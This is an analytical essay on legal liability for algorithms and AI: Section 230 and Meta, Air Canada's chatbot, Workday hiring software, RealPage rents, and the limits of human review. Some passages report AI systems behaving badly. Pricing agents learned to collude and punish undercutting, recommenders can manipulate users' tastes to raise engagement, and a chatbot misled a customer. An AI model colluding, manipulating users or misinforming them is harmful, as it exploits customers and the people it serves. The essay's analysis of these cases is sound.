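Biedscheid's reasons for sparing the algorithm are hard to reconcile with his ruling on liability. Section 230 bars both lawsuits and liability under state laws that conflict with it, so it does not obviously allow a judge to make Meta pay for the effects of a recommender while forbidding him to change it. The nuisance finding might stand on the notifications, the introductions to strangers and the poor disclosure of risks. But Biedscheid also described the platforms' purpose and effect as optimising engagement, and found that algorithmic recommendations could trap users in harmful loops. On appeal, Meta could argue that his reasons for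 sparing the algorithm also defeat much of the liability, and the state could argue that the liability ruling supports ordering changes to the algorithm.

The precedents Biedscheid cited contain a similar tension. In *Lemmon* and a 2025 Nevada case against TikTok, judges allowed claims about a company's duty to make a safe product. In *Anderson*, judges treated the algorithm's output as the company's own expression. Biedscheid used all three to reject immunity, but if a recommendation is expression, an order to change it raises the First Amendment problem he later faced.

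For now, Meta owes money for harm that its objective contributed to, but it remains free to choose that objective. Whether the payment changes that choice depends on how the cost compares with what Meta earns from engagement.

Meta said it would appeal, and more than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts have brought public nuisance lawsuits against social media companies (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). Torrez expected the appeal to take months or years (KANW, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period for its other duties will pause during an appeal.

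### The August ruling on immunity

Thousands of similar federal lawsuits are before one judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She ruled that Section 230 barred claims about some publishing-related features but not the other claims. Meta and TikTok appealed at once. Defendants normally have to wait for a final judgment, but can sometimes appeal earlier if the law gives them a right not to face a lawsuit at all.

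On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit" (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). The panel therefore did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers had drawn the line between features correctly, and Meta can raise the question again after a final judgment. Hamit reports 3,137 pending cases, while Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports 2,400 and adds that several states seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta were due to begin a trial on 18 August.

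Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling makes it harder for services of any size to get lawsuits over users' speech dismissed early. This matters most to small services. Meta can afford years of litigation, but a volunteer who runs a forum might remove lawful posts, or close the forum, to avoid a case she would eventually win.

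### The feed as a mirror

California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, regulates recommenders directly. It bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behaviour without verifiable parental consent, limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day, and turns off personalisation by default. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal judge, Edward Davila, to block these provisions, arguing that curating a teenager's feed is free speech under *Moody*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that Davila refused on 5 August.

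Davila accepted that content moderation can be expressive, since a decision to ban material about self-harm is a value judgement. Personalisation seemed different to him, and he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because an algorithm predicts that she will watch them, not to express a view about cats. He was ruling on a request for a preliminary injunction, so he decided only that the companies were unlikely to win their free-speech challenge.

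The cat example supports his legal point, but a mirror is a poor description of a recommender. A mirror reflects whatever is in front of it, while a platform decides whether to count a user's clicks, her viewing time or her answers to a survey, and each would produce a different feed. Simulations by Carroll and his colleagues also showed that a system that maximises long-term engagement can do better by changing her tastes, whereas a mirror has no goal that changing her face would serve. A better reason for the same result would be that a platform's choices about what to count are commercial decisions about how to hold attention and express no opinion about the clips.

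Describing a feed as only a reflection of its user could also help the platforms elsewhere, because a company could then say that it adds nothing to the content. This is the neutral-tool argument from *Force*.

### Can both defences hold?

A company contradicts itself if it tells one court that its ranking expresses no judgement and another that the ranking expresses the company's own judgement. But it does not need to be neutral to claim immunity under Section 230. The law protects publishers, and Congress passed it partly so that online services could use their judgement about what to remove.

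The editor of a poetry anthology expresses her taste by choosing the poems, but she does not write them. A legislature could respect her freedom to choose and also exempt her from liability for a libel in one of the poems. A platform can make the same argument without contradicting itself, and the Fourth Circuit's reasoning in *M.P.* would support it.

| Description of the feed | Is it protected speech? | Does Section 230 apply? | Where judges used it |
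|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own speech | Yes | No | *Anderson* |
| Editing of other people's speech | It would usually be | Yes | *M.P.* |
| A mirror of users' interests | No | Undecided, though platforms could argue that it does | The SB 976 ruling |
| A set of product features | Not enough to prevent liability | No | Los Angeles and New Mexico |

To be consistent, the platform can no longer call itself passive. An editor who chose a poem knowing that it would lead a child to hurt himself may deserve blame even if nobody can sue her. Section 230 would spare the company liability as a matter of policy, without implying that the company did nothing.

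*Anderson* is harder for this argument because the harm depended on both the video and TikTok's recommendation of it to Nylah. Section 230's wording is unclear about cases where another person's content and the platform's own act together cause the harm. Even without immunity, TikTok could argue that the First Amendment limits its liability.

A platform might instead claim each defence for a different part of its system. It could say that its ban on self-harm videos is editorial, and that its ranking of the remaining videos by predicted viewing time is neutral. This avoids the contradiction, but it leaves the ranking, which most of the recent lawsuits attack, without free-speech protection. The parts are also hard to separate. An engineer can lower the score of disturbing videos instead of banning them, which combines a value judgement and a prediction in one number, and a judge would need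 to see the formula to tell the two apart.

### Is design liability just liability for content?

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) argues that a platform's design cannot be separated from its content. In its example, every post on Instagram is a video of paint drying, but the infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications stay the same. Nobody would become addicted, so the content must cause the harm. The article also quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor who calls the line between design choices and publication decisions illusory because what social media services offer is third-party content. Every search engine and forum decides how to order what people post, and if plaintiffs can call each of these decisions a design choice, Section 230 protects almost nothing.

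Judge Kuhl partly answered this before the Los Angeles trial, when she wrote that a company can still be liable for a feature such as infinite scroll if the feature impelled someone to keep consuming harmful content. The paint example shows that the design needs appealing content to do harm, but it does not show that the design contributes nothing.

The opposite experiment would keep every post on Instagram but show posts in order of time, stop at the end of the new ones, and send no notifications at night. If a teenager then sleeps two hours longer, the design was keeping her awake, and it hardly matters whether she was watching football or make-up tutorials. A jury could accept her claim without deciding that any post was harmful. Nylah Anderson, by contrast, would not have died in this way if TikTok had kept the same feed but had no Blackout Challenge videos, so a claim about TikTok's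 design in her case depends heavily on what those videos contained.

Techdirt's objection is therefore weak against claims about notifications and like counts, and strongest against claims about recommendations of particular content. Judge Biedscheid ruled against Meta but made almost the same distinction when he chose his remedies, which gives the objection some support. The worry about smaller services also remains, because a forum's owner may not be able to predict how a jury will classify her sorting algorithm.

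### The European approach

European law has a version of the neutral-tool argument. It exempts a host from liability for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a dispute over sellers who infringed L'Oréal's trade marks, the EU's Court of Justice held that a host loses this exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the material. Helping sellers to optimise the presentation of their offers, or promoting those offers, can count as an active role.

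Read literally, that would cover any recommender, since recommenders exist to promote some items over others. But the same court ruled in a 2021 case about YouTube that recommending videos based on users' profiles or preferences is not enough to show that a platform has specific knowledge of illegal content. A fully automated feed can therefore usually keep the exemption, and a host that avoids learning what its software promotes may be less likely to lose it than one that checks.

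The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps the exemption but makes it less important, by imposing duties on platforms that apply whether or not their recommenders are passive tools. Online platforms, apart from the smallest, must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling. They must assess the risks that their recommenders create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and reduce them, if necessary by changing the algorithms. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

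Enforcement has been slower than these powers suggest. In 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw a scheme that rewarded EU users for watching videos. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling, because its apps kept returning them to the profiled one. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender the following month.

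In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender. It proposed that TikTok change the basic design of its service, including the features that Biedscheid later decided he could not alter. TikTok rejected the finding, which carried no penalty. At that point the Commission had not fined any platform over its recommender.

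## Can a firm disown what its automated system decided?

A platform that recommends a harmful clip can point out that somebody else made it, but a firm whose own software misquotes a refund policy, rejects a job applicant or sets a rent cannot blame somebody else's content. To avoid liability, it has to deny responsibility for what the software did. Firms have tried this by suggesting that the system acted for itself, that they only supplied the software, or that nobody agreed to the outcome.

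### "The system acted for itself"

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while looking for flights. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice Given by Website* recounts that the chatbot suggested he could claim the reduced fare after travelling on a regular ticket. It also linked to another page of the website, which contradicted this advice.

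Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small disputes. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) identifies this passage as one of the two key ones.

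*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Rivers found the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

Air Canada does not seem to have said outright that the chatbot was a legal person. Rivers inferred that this was its argument, which was fair, because no weaker claim would have helped the airline. If the chatbot was part of the website, Air Canada made the false statement itself. If it was more like a call-centre clerk, Air Canada would normally be liable as its employer.

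The decision has little formal authority, since the tribunal's rulings do not bind the courts. Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, while Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The case was also easy, because Air Canada had a written policy and anyone could tell from it that the chatbot's answer was wrong. The parcel company had no such document for its routing software, which had to choose between streets that all led to the right address.

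California has since enacted a similar rule. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes her bill, AB 316, as a simple guardrail for cases in which AI causes harm. The bill became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute defines AI broadly enough to include a feed or a route planner. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition narrow.

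AB 316 is narrow because a defendant can still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a defendant can also present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the routing accident had happened in California, the parcel company could not have defended itself by saying that the software chose the school street by itself. It could still have argued, with much the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen the choice. AB 316 therefore stops a firm from using a system's autonomy as an excuse in itself, but does not solve Matthias's problem about foresight.

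### "We only supply the software"

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) recounts that every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. (This is a different Chang from the co-author of *Operational Agency*.)

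The main federal laws against discrimination at work cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that they did not cover a software vendor, but Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in July 2024. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to its software the traditional employer function of deciding whom to reject and whom to consider further. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. Lin also reasoned that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating a function to a person and delegating it to a program. Mukherjee and Chang quote her warning that such a distinction would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* observes that she relied heavily on how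 much the software could decide automatically.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley proceed on disparate impact, which means a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. Suppose a filter advances 300 of 1,000 applicants under forty and 180 of 1,000 older applicants, so the older group's success rate is 60% of the younger group's. The older applicants can challenge the filter without showing that anyone intended this result, and the defendant can then try to justify the criteria that produced it.

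A legal agent acts under its principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them in real time, which makes it difficult to call Workday the employer's agent. Chang answers that an employer needs only the right to control its agent, even if it rarely uses that right. The employer can cancel the contract, reconfigure or switch off features, audit the results and override individual decisions. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law also accepts that someone can be an agent even if the principal may not direct their professional judgement. Chang coins the term "Functional Control Inversion" for an employer handing screening to a vendor whose software then largely determines the decision.

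The right to cancel a contract is a weak basis for the ruling on its own, because customers have that right with most suppliers. Delegation is a better basis. Chang makes roughly this distinction, between a vendor whose software scores applicants and one that supplies only a database. But many products fall between the two, such as a program that sorts applications by date. It doesn't evaluate the applicants, but it can still determine who gets the job if the recruiter reads only the first fifty.

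Treating the vendor as an agent does not excuse the employer. In June 2026 Workday argued that its liability under California's employment law should depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin disagreed and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. An applicant might therefore have a claim against both the vendor and the employer.

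*Louis v. SafeRent*, a case about software that scores prospective tenants, also involved a vendor and its customer. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent's scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers by giving too much weight to credit history and too little to the government's guaranteed contribution to the rent. Mukherjee and Chang report that the judge let housing discrimination claims proceed against both SafeRent and a landlord. SafeRent later settled and agreed to restrict its scoring of voucher holders for five years.

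The Workday case has grown since 2024 but has not gone to trial. In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide group action for the age claims. Workday disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be the largest ever certified. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that the ruling let Mobley notify other applicants, and that Workday could later present evidence that their situations were too different for a group action. Workday says the ruling relied on "allegations, not evidence", according to People of Color in Tech (2026).

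In January 2026 Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims about age. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken this view. A California court had taken the opposite view in 2017, but Workday said that decision was no longer valid because it had deferred to the federal employment regulator, and the Supreme Court had told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judge Lin replied that the 2017 decision did not depend on deference, and Workday sought permission to appeal in late March. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thought that Lin's order of 6 March had changed little.

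Chang argues that *Loper Bright* cannot remove the agency theory, which rests on the ordinary legal meaning of the word "agent" in the statute. The theory also does not depend on the regulator's guidance on hiring software, which the regulator withdrew in January 2025, or on the government bringing disparate-impact cases. President Trump told agencies that April to make such cases a low priority, but private plaintiffs can still sue. By the June 2026 ruling, no judge or jury had decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

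### "No one agreed anything"

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only to agreements. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and separately decide to keep their prices high do not break it. Firms that leave pricing to software can therefore say that they made no agreement with their competitors, and sometimes this is true.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude without being told to. In the basic set-up, two programs sold similar products in a simulated market, each choosing one of 15 prices every round. Each program could base its choice only on the prices both had charged in the previous round, and the two could not exchange messages. Both used Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their simulated news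 feed, and each program's reward was its own profit.

The researchers measured collusion by comparing profits with two benchmarks:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each firm would earn £100 a day under competition and £150 by pricing together as a monopoly, a firm that earns £140 has a profit gain of 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. The programs typically reached profit gains of 70% to 90%.

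High prices alone might only show that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to near their earlier levels. The response usually made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had thus learned to punish undercutting, as members of a human cartel do, though no programmer had written a rule for it.

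Calvano and colleagues also varied the costs, the demand and the number of firms. The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year, so a firm would probably have to train its program in a simulation first. The experiment shows that independent programs can learn to collude, but gives little evidence of how often they do so in real markets, where demand shifts and competitors change their software.

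The case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, is different because the landlords shared a supplier. The US Justice Department's August 2024 complaint, as Mukherjee and Chang describe it, alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on signed leases and future occupancy, which the software used to recommend a rent for each flat. Landlords' staff had to justify rejecting a recommendation, and RealPage's "pricing advisors" dealt with disagreements. In a separate lawsuit by tenants, a federal judge in Tennessee found it plausible that the landlords had made an unlawful agreement by delegating their pricing to a common decision-maker. Such an agreement did not require them to discuss any particular rent. In November 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to settlements worth $141.8 million with 27 defendants, which also had to stop sharing such data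 with RealPage.

The Justice Department proposed its own settlement with RealPage in the same month. It barred RealPage from using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and let it train its models only on confidential data at least a year old. RealPage also had to remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid the government no penalty. This settlement regulates what goes into RealPage's formula and how the formula treats a price cut, whereas the New Mexico judge left Meta's ranking formula alone.

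New state laws make it harder for firms that share pricing software to argue that they never agreed on prices. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that coordinates rents by combining several owners' data, even if the data are public. California's AB 325, in effect since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices. It also lets plaintiffs begin a case without first ruling out that the firms acted independently.

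Neither law is aimed at the situation Calvano and colleagues simulated. If two shops build separate programs that learn to punish each other's discounts, there is no shared algorithm or supplier and perhaps no agreement. Customers pay the same high prices as under a cartel, and both managers can truthfully say they only asked for more profit.

### Liability without a guilty mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. If software has no intentions, a firm might escape these rules by using software in place of people. Ayres and Balkin want courts to apply objective standards, based on how an actor behaves rather than what it thinks. A court could treat a program as intending the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether it behaved with reasonable care.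 The people and firms that design and use the program would be liable. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with software should not lower a firm's duty of care.

Holding software to the same standard as a human employee works well in the Air Canada case. If a clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline would have been held responsible whether or not the clerk meant to mislead him. The standard is less useful for the two shops. A human manager who decides alone may lawfully match a competitor's price or respond to a discount with a discount, so the same standard permits software to do this too. To prohibit the result, legislators would have to make it unlawful even without an agreement.

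Courts would also have to choose what to compare the software with. A self-driving car might have fewer accidents than an average driver and still make a mistake that almost no driver would make. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Mukherjee and Chang recount that its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A court might excuse Cruise if it compared the car's overall safety with that of human drivers, but not if it compared the car's response with what a careful driver would do after hitting someone.

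The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the rules will apply to products that reach the market after that date. In the United States, courts have often refused to treat software as a product, though in 2025 a Florida judge let a product-liability claim over a chatbot's design proceed.

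A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if software or a software update under its control caused the defect.

The new rules could help the girl's parents in the routing example if the accident happened in the EU and the rules covered the software. The parents would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the accident. Their biggest practical problem is that the companies hold the records. But if they had a plausible claim, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refused. A court could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made the proof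 excessively difficult and the claim was likely to be true.

The directive would not help Moffatt, Mobley or RealPage's tenants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. For the harms it leaves out, victims need another legal basis, which often requires proving that somebody was at fault. The directive also lets a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

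### The Operational Agency framework

Mukherjee and Chang designed the Operational Agency framework for those cases. They propose that a court examine three features of a system and treat each as evidence about the people behind it.

| Feature of the system | What it is evidence of | Where a court would look | What would suggest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The objective, the reward used in training, the data used to adapt the model | A reward for getting round copyright protection |
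| Prediction | Foresight | Risk scores, logged warnings, patterns in the training data | A logged warning that the developer ignored |
| Safety design | Care | Filters, testing, approval steps | A filter that users can easily evade when a sturdier one was practical |

One approach is to compare an automated system's objective to a company policy. Courts already infer a company's intent from its policies and attribute its employees' combined knowledge to the company. The objective can also indicate the degree of fault. Training a system to imitate a competitor's protected packaging would be direct evidence of intent. An instruction to maximise engagement at all costs might show recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably promoted harmful content.

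For safety design they use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is one that a careful person would take if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bias audit costs a vendor $200,000 and that without it there is a 10% chance of a $5 million loss to wrongly rejected applicants. The expected loss is $500,000, so the vendor should pay for the audit. Mukherjee and Chang expect the system's own risk scores to help a court estimate the probability and size of the loss.

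A court then uses a causal graph to divide the fault. The graph's nodes are people, companies and AI systems, and its arrows represent influence, such as a design choice or an instruction. The court rates each arrow heavy, moderate or light according to the three features. An AI system counts only as a link through which fault passes back to people.

In the market report example, the developer bears substantial liability if it rewarded speed over legality, ignored logged warnings about copying and relied on a blocklist that was easy to evade. A user who innocently requested a report bears little, particularly if the software never showed her that it had launched other agents. If she had ordered it to bypass a competitor's access controls, she would bear substantial liability too, and the developer might still share it for making the tool so easy to exploit.

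### The hiring case

The graph for *Mobley* needs arrows to the screening software from Workday, which designed it, and from each employer, which chose to use it. Mukherjee and Chang concentrate on Workday. They argue that its software is designed to rank candidates by their similarity to people who were successful in the past. If employers used to favour younger applicants, the software will learn to favour them too. They also argue that Workday could foresee this, because regulators and researchers had warned about biased hiring software. The employers would be judged separately, by how carefully they checked the product before adopting it.

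The analysis explains how a neutral-looking goal can produce a discriminatory result, but parts of it are weak. Maatman and colleagues say that Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed features, compares an applicant's skills with those the job requires. If that is all it does, the bias would have to come from something other than the profiles of past employees. Mukherjee and Chang's evidence of foresight also includes May 2023 guidance on hiring software and the employment regulator's April 2024 brief. Both came after Mobley sued, so they are better evidence of what Workday knew in later applicants' cases than in his. The Justice Department's guidance on disability does not have this problem because it dates from May 2022, before he sued.

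They say little about Workday's actual safeguards and never assign its arrow a weight. Their evidence of intent is also of limited use here, since disparate impact does not require intent. Whether Workday counts as an agent depends on what its customers delegated to it, which is separate from whether it was at fault. The objective helps settle the question of agency, because software designed to rank people does more than store their applications.

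### Tracing fault or assuming it

A court can use the framework to locate fault more than to define it. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that whoever decides the facts must set the weights, and that causation and damages need separate proof. For example, under the Hand formula, if the court in the audit example valued the applicants' loss at $1 million instead of $5 million, the expected loss would be $100,000 and the vendor could reasonably skip the audit. The software's logs might help establish how often it rejects qualified older applicants, but not how much a lost chance of a job is worth.

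The framework is more useful where a standard already exists. In the Cruise case, Mukherjee and Chang could cite documents in which Waymo and Mobileye, two other developers, described bringing a vehicle to a safe stop. Cruise itself identified the attempt to pull over as the defect when it recalled 950 cars. A court could compare these designs and conclude that a safer one was practical. Hiring software has no equally obvious safe alternative, because people disagree about what a fair ranking would be.

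Nobody is at fault under the framework, either, if reasonable inquiry could not have revealed the risk and the system's predictions did not flag it. Mukherjee and Chang regard this as protection for careful developers. They therefore accept some of the cases that worried Matthias, and leave legislators to decide whether the victims should be paid anyway.

How much fault a court can trace depends on the evidence it sees. Mukherjee and Chang expect logs, test results and objectives to be available through the ordinary exchange of evidence before a trial. But if logged warnings can prove that a developer knew of a risk, the developer has a reason to log fewer of them. Mukherjee and Chang reply that a court can also hold a developer responsible for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed. That removes part of the advantage of not looking for risks, though the plaintiff then has to reconstruct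 the tests herself.

Maatman and colleagues report that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday give the *Mobley* plaintiffs the results of its bias testing. The results were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday's public mention that it tests for bias did not change this. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies organise their own testing in this way.

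Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so these reports could show what it knew about unequal results. She refused to make it produce its customers' records of applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. The plaintiffs had already demanded such records from other organisations, and some had told them to ask Workday.

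## Does a human reviewer keep the decision?

A firm that cannot blame its software can have a person approve the software's decisions. A recruiter confirms each rejection, or a clerk approves each claim, and the firm then says that a human made the decision. This review protects the people affected only if the reviewer can tell good decisions from bad ones.

Suppose an insurer's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every claim. She corrects 15 of the errors but also overrules 19 of the 950 decisions that were right. She has now signed 54 wrong decisions, four more than the software made on its own. Of these, 35 are the software's errors and 19 are hers.

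She is not especially careless. She catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrules only 2% of the correct decisions. But the software makes 19 correct decisions for every error, so she has far more chances to do harm than good. Review reduces the number of errors only if

share of errors caught × number of errors > share of correct decisions overruled × number of correct decisions

Here the left side is 0.30 × 50 = 15 and the right side is 0.02 × 950 = 19, so the reviewer slightly increases the number of errors, from 50 to 54. If the software were worse and got 200 claims wrong, she would correct 60 errors and add 16, reducing the total to 156.

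All errors count equally in the total, however serious they are. If the reviewer's 15 corrections restored treatment to very ill people and her 19 mistakes were small overpayments, the insurer's customers would be right to want her to review decisions. The insurer could learn how serious the errors were only by checking a sample of her decisions, because she signs them all the same way.

### How people and software do together

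*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task, separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the insurer's reviewer does.

They compared the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points above people alone and 2 points below the better of people alone or AI alone.

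The averages hide a large difference between tasks. One group of researchers ran three tasks with the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software. Two of them came out in opposite ways:

| Task | People alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. The second result is a problem for oversight, because organisations often adopt software where it outperforms their staff.

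Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The overall result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies.

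These figures do not show that organisations should remove the person. "The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because an insurer may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is more accurate on a given kind of claim. The experiments also mostly measure speed, accuracy or quality, but a claimant may value a reviewer who can listen to her and explain a refusal, even if the reviewer makes no fewer mistakes.

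Automation bias is part of the problem. It leads people to accept wrong advice and also to miss problems when the system gives no alert, as Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were. But people also reject good advice. Green cites several experiments in which people typically chose wrongly when to depart from an algorithm's recommendation, even though seeing it had made their predictions more accurate overall.

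### When reviewers catch the errors

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The software estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. For a period, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied that period and found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score. Green acknowledges the study as evidence that staff could override many of the tool's errors.

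The staff probably did well because they had information that the score left out, such as what the caller had alleged. The insurer's reviewer may have only the file that the software has already read. The county's staff also had experience making the same decision without a score, so they resembled the people who were good at identifying birds.

Judges have also been free to override software, with worse results. Green reports that in several parts of the United States, judges often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised the number of people in jail. A judge may have reasons the software does not consider, so a higher detention rate does not prove that she was mistaken. Green also cites evidence that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is much harder to defend.

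### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. She was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

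A reviewer who takes over from the system needs skills that she no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, but after months of watching a machine she may overshoot and have to correct herself, as an inexperienced operator does. She also needs more skill than usual, because she takes over when something has gone wrong.

The reviewer also needs to understand the plant, and people forget knowledge they do not use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire this knowledge. Even an expert needs to know what the plant is doing when taking over. Manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

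Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

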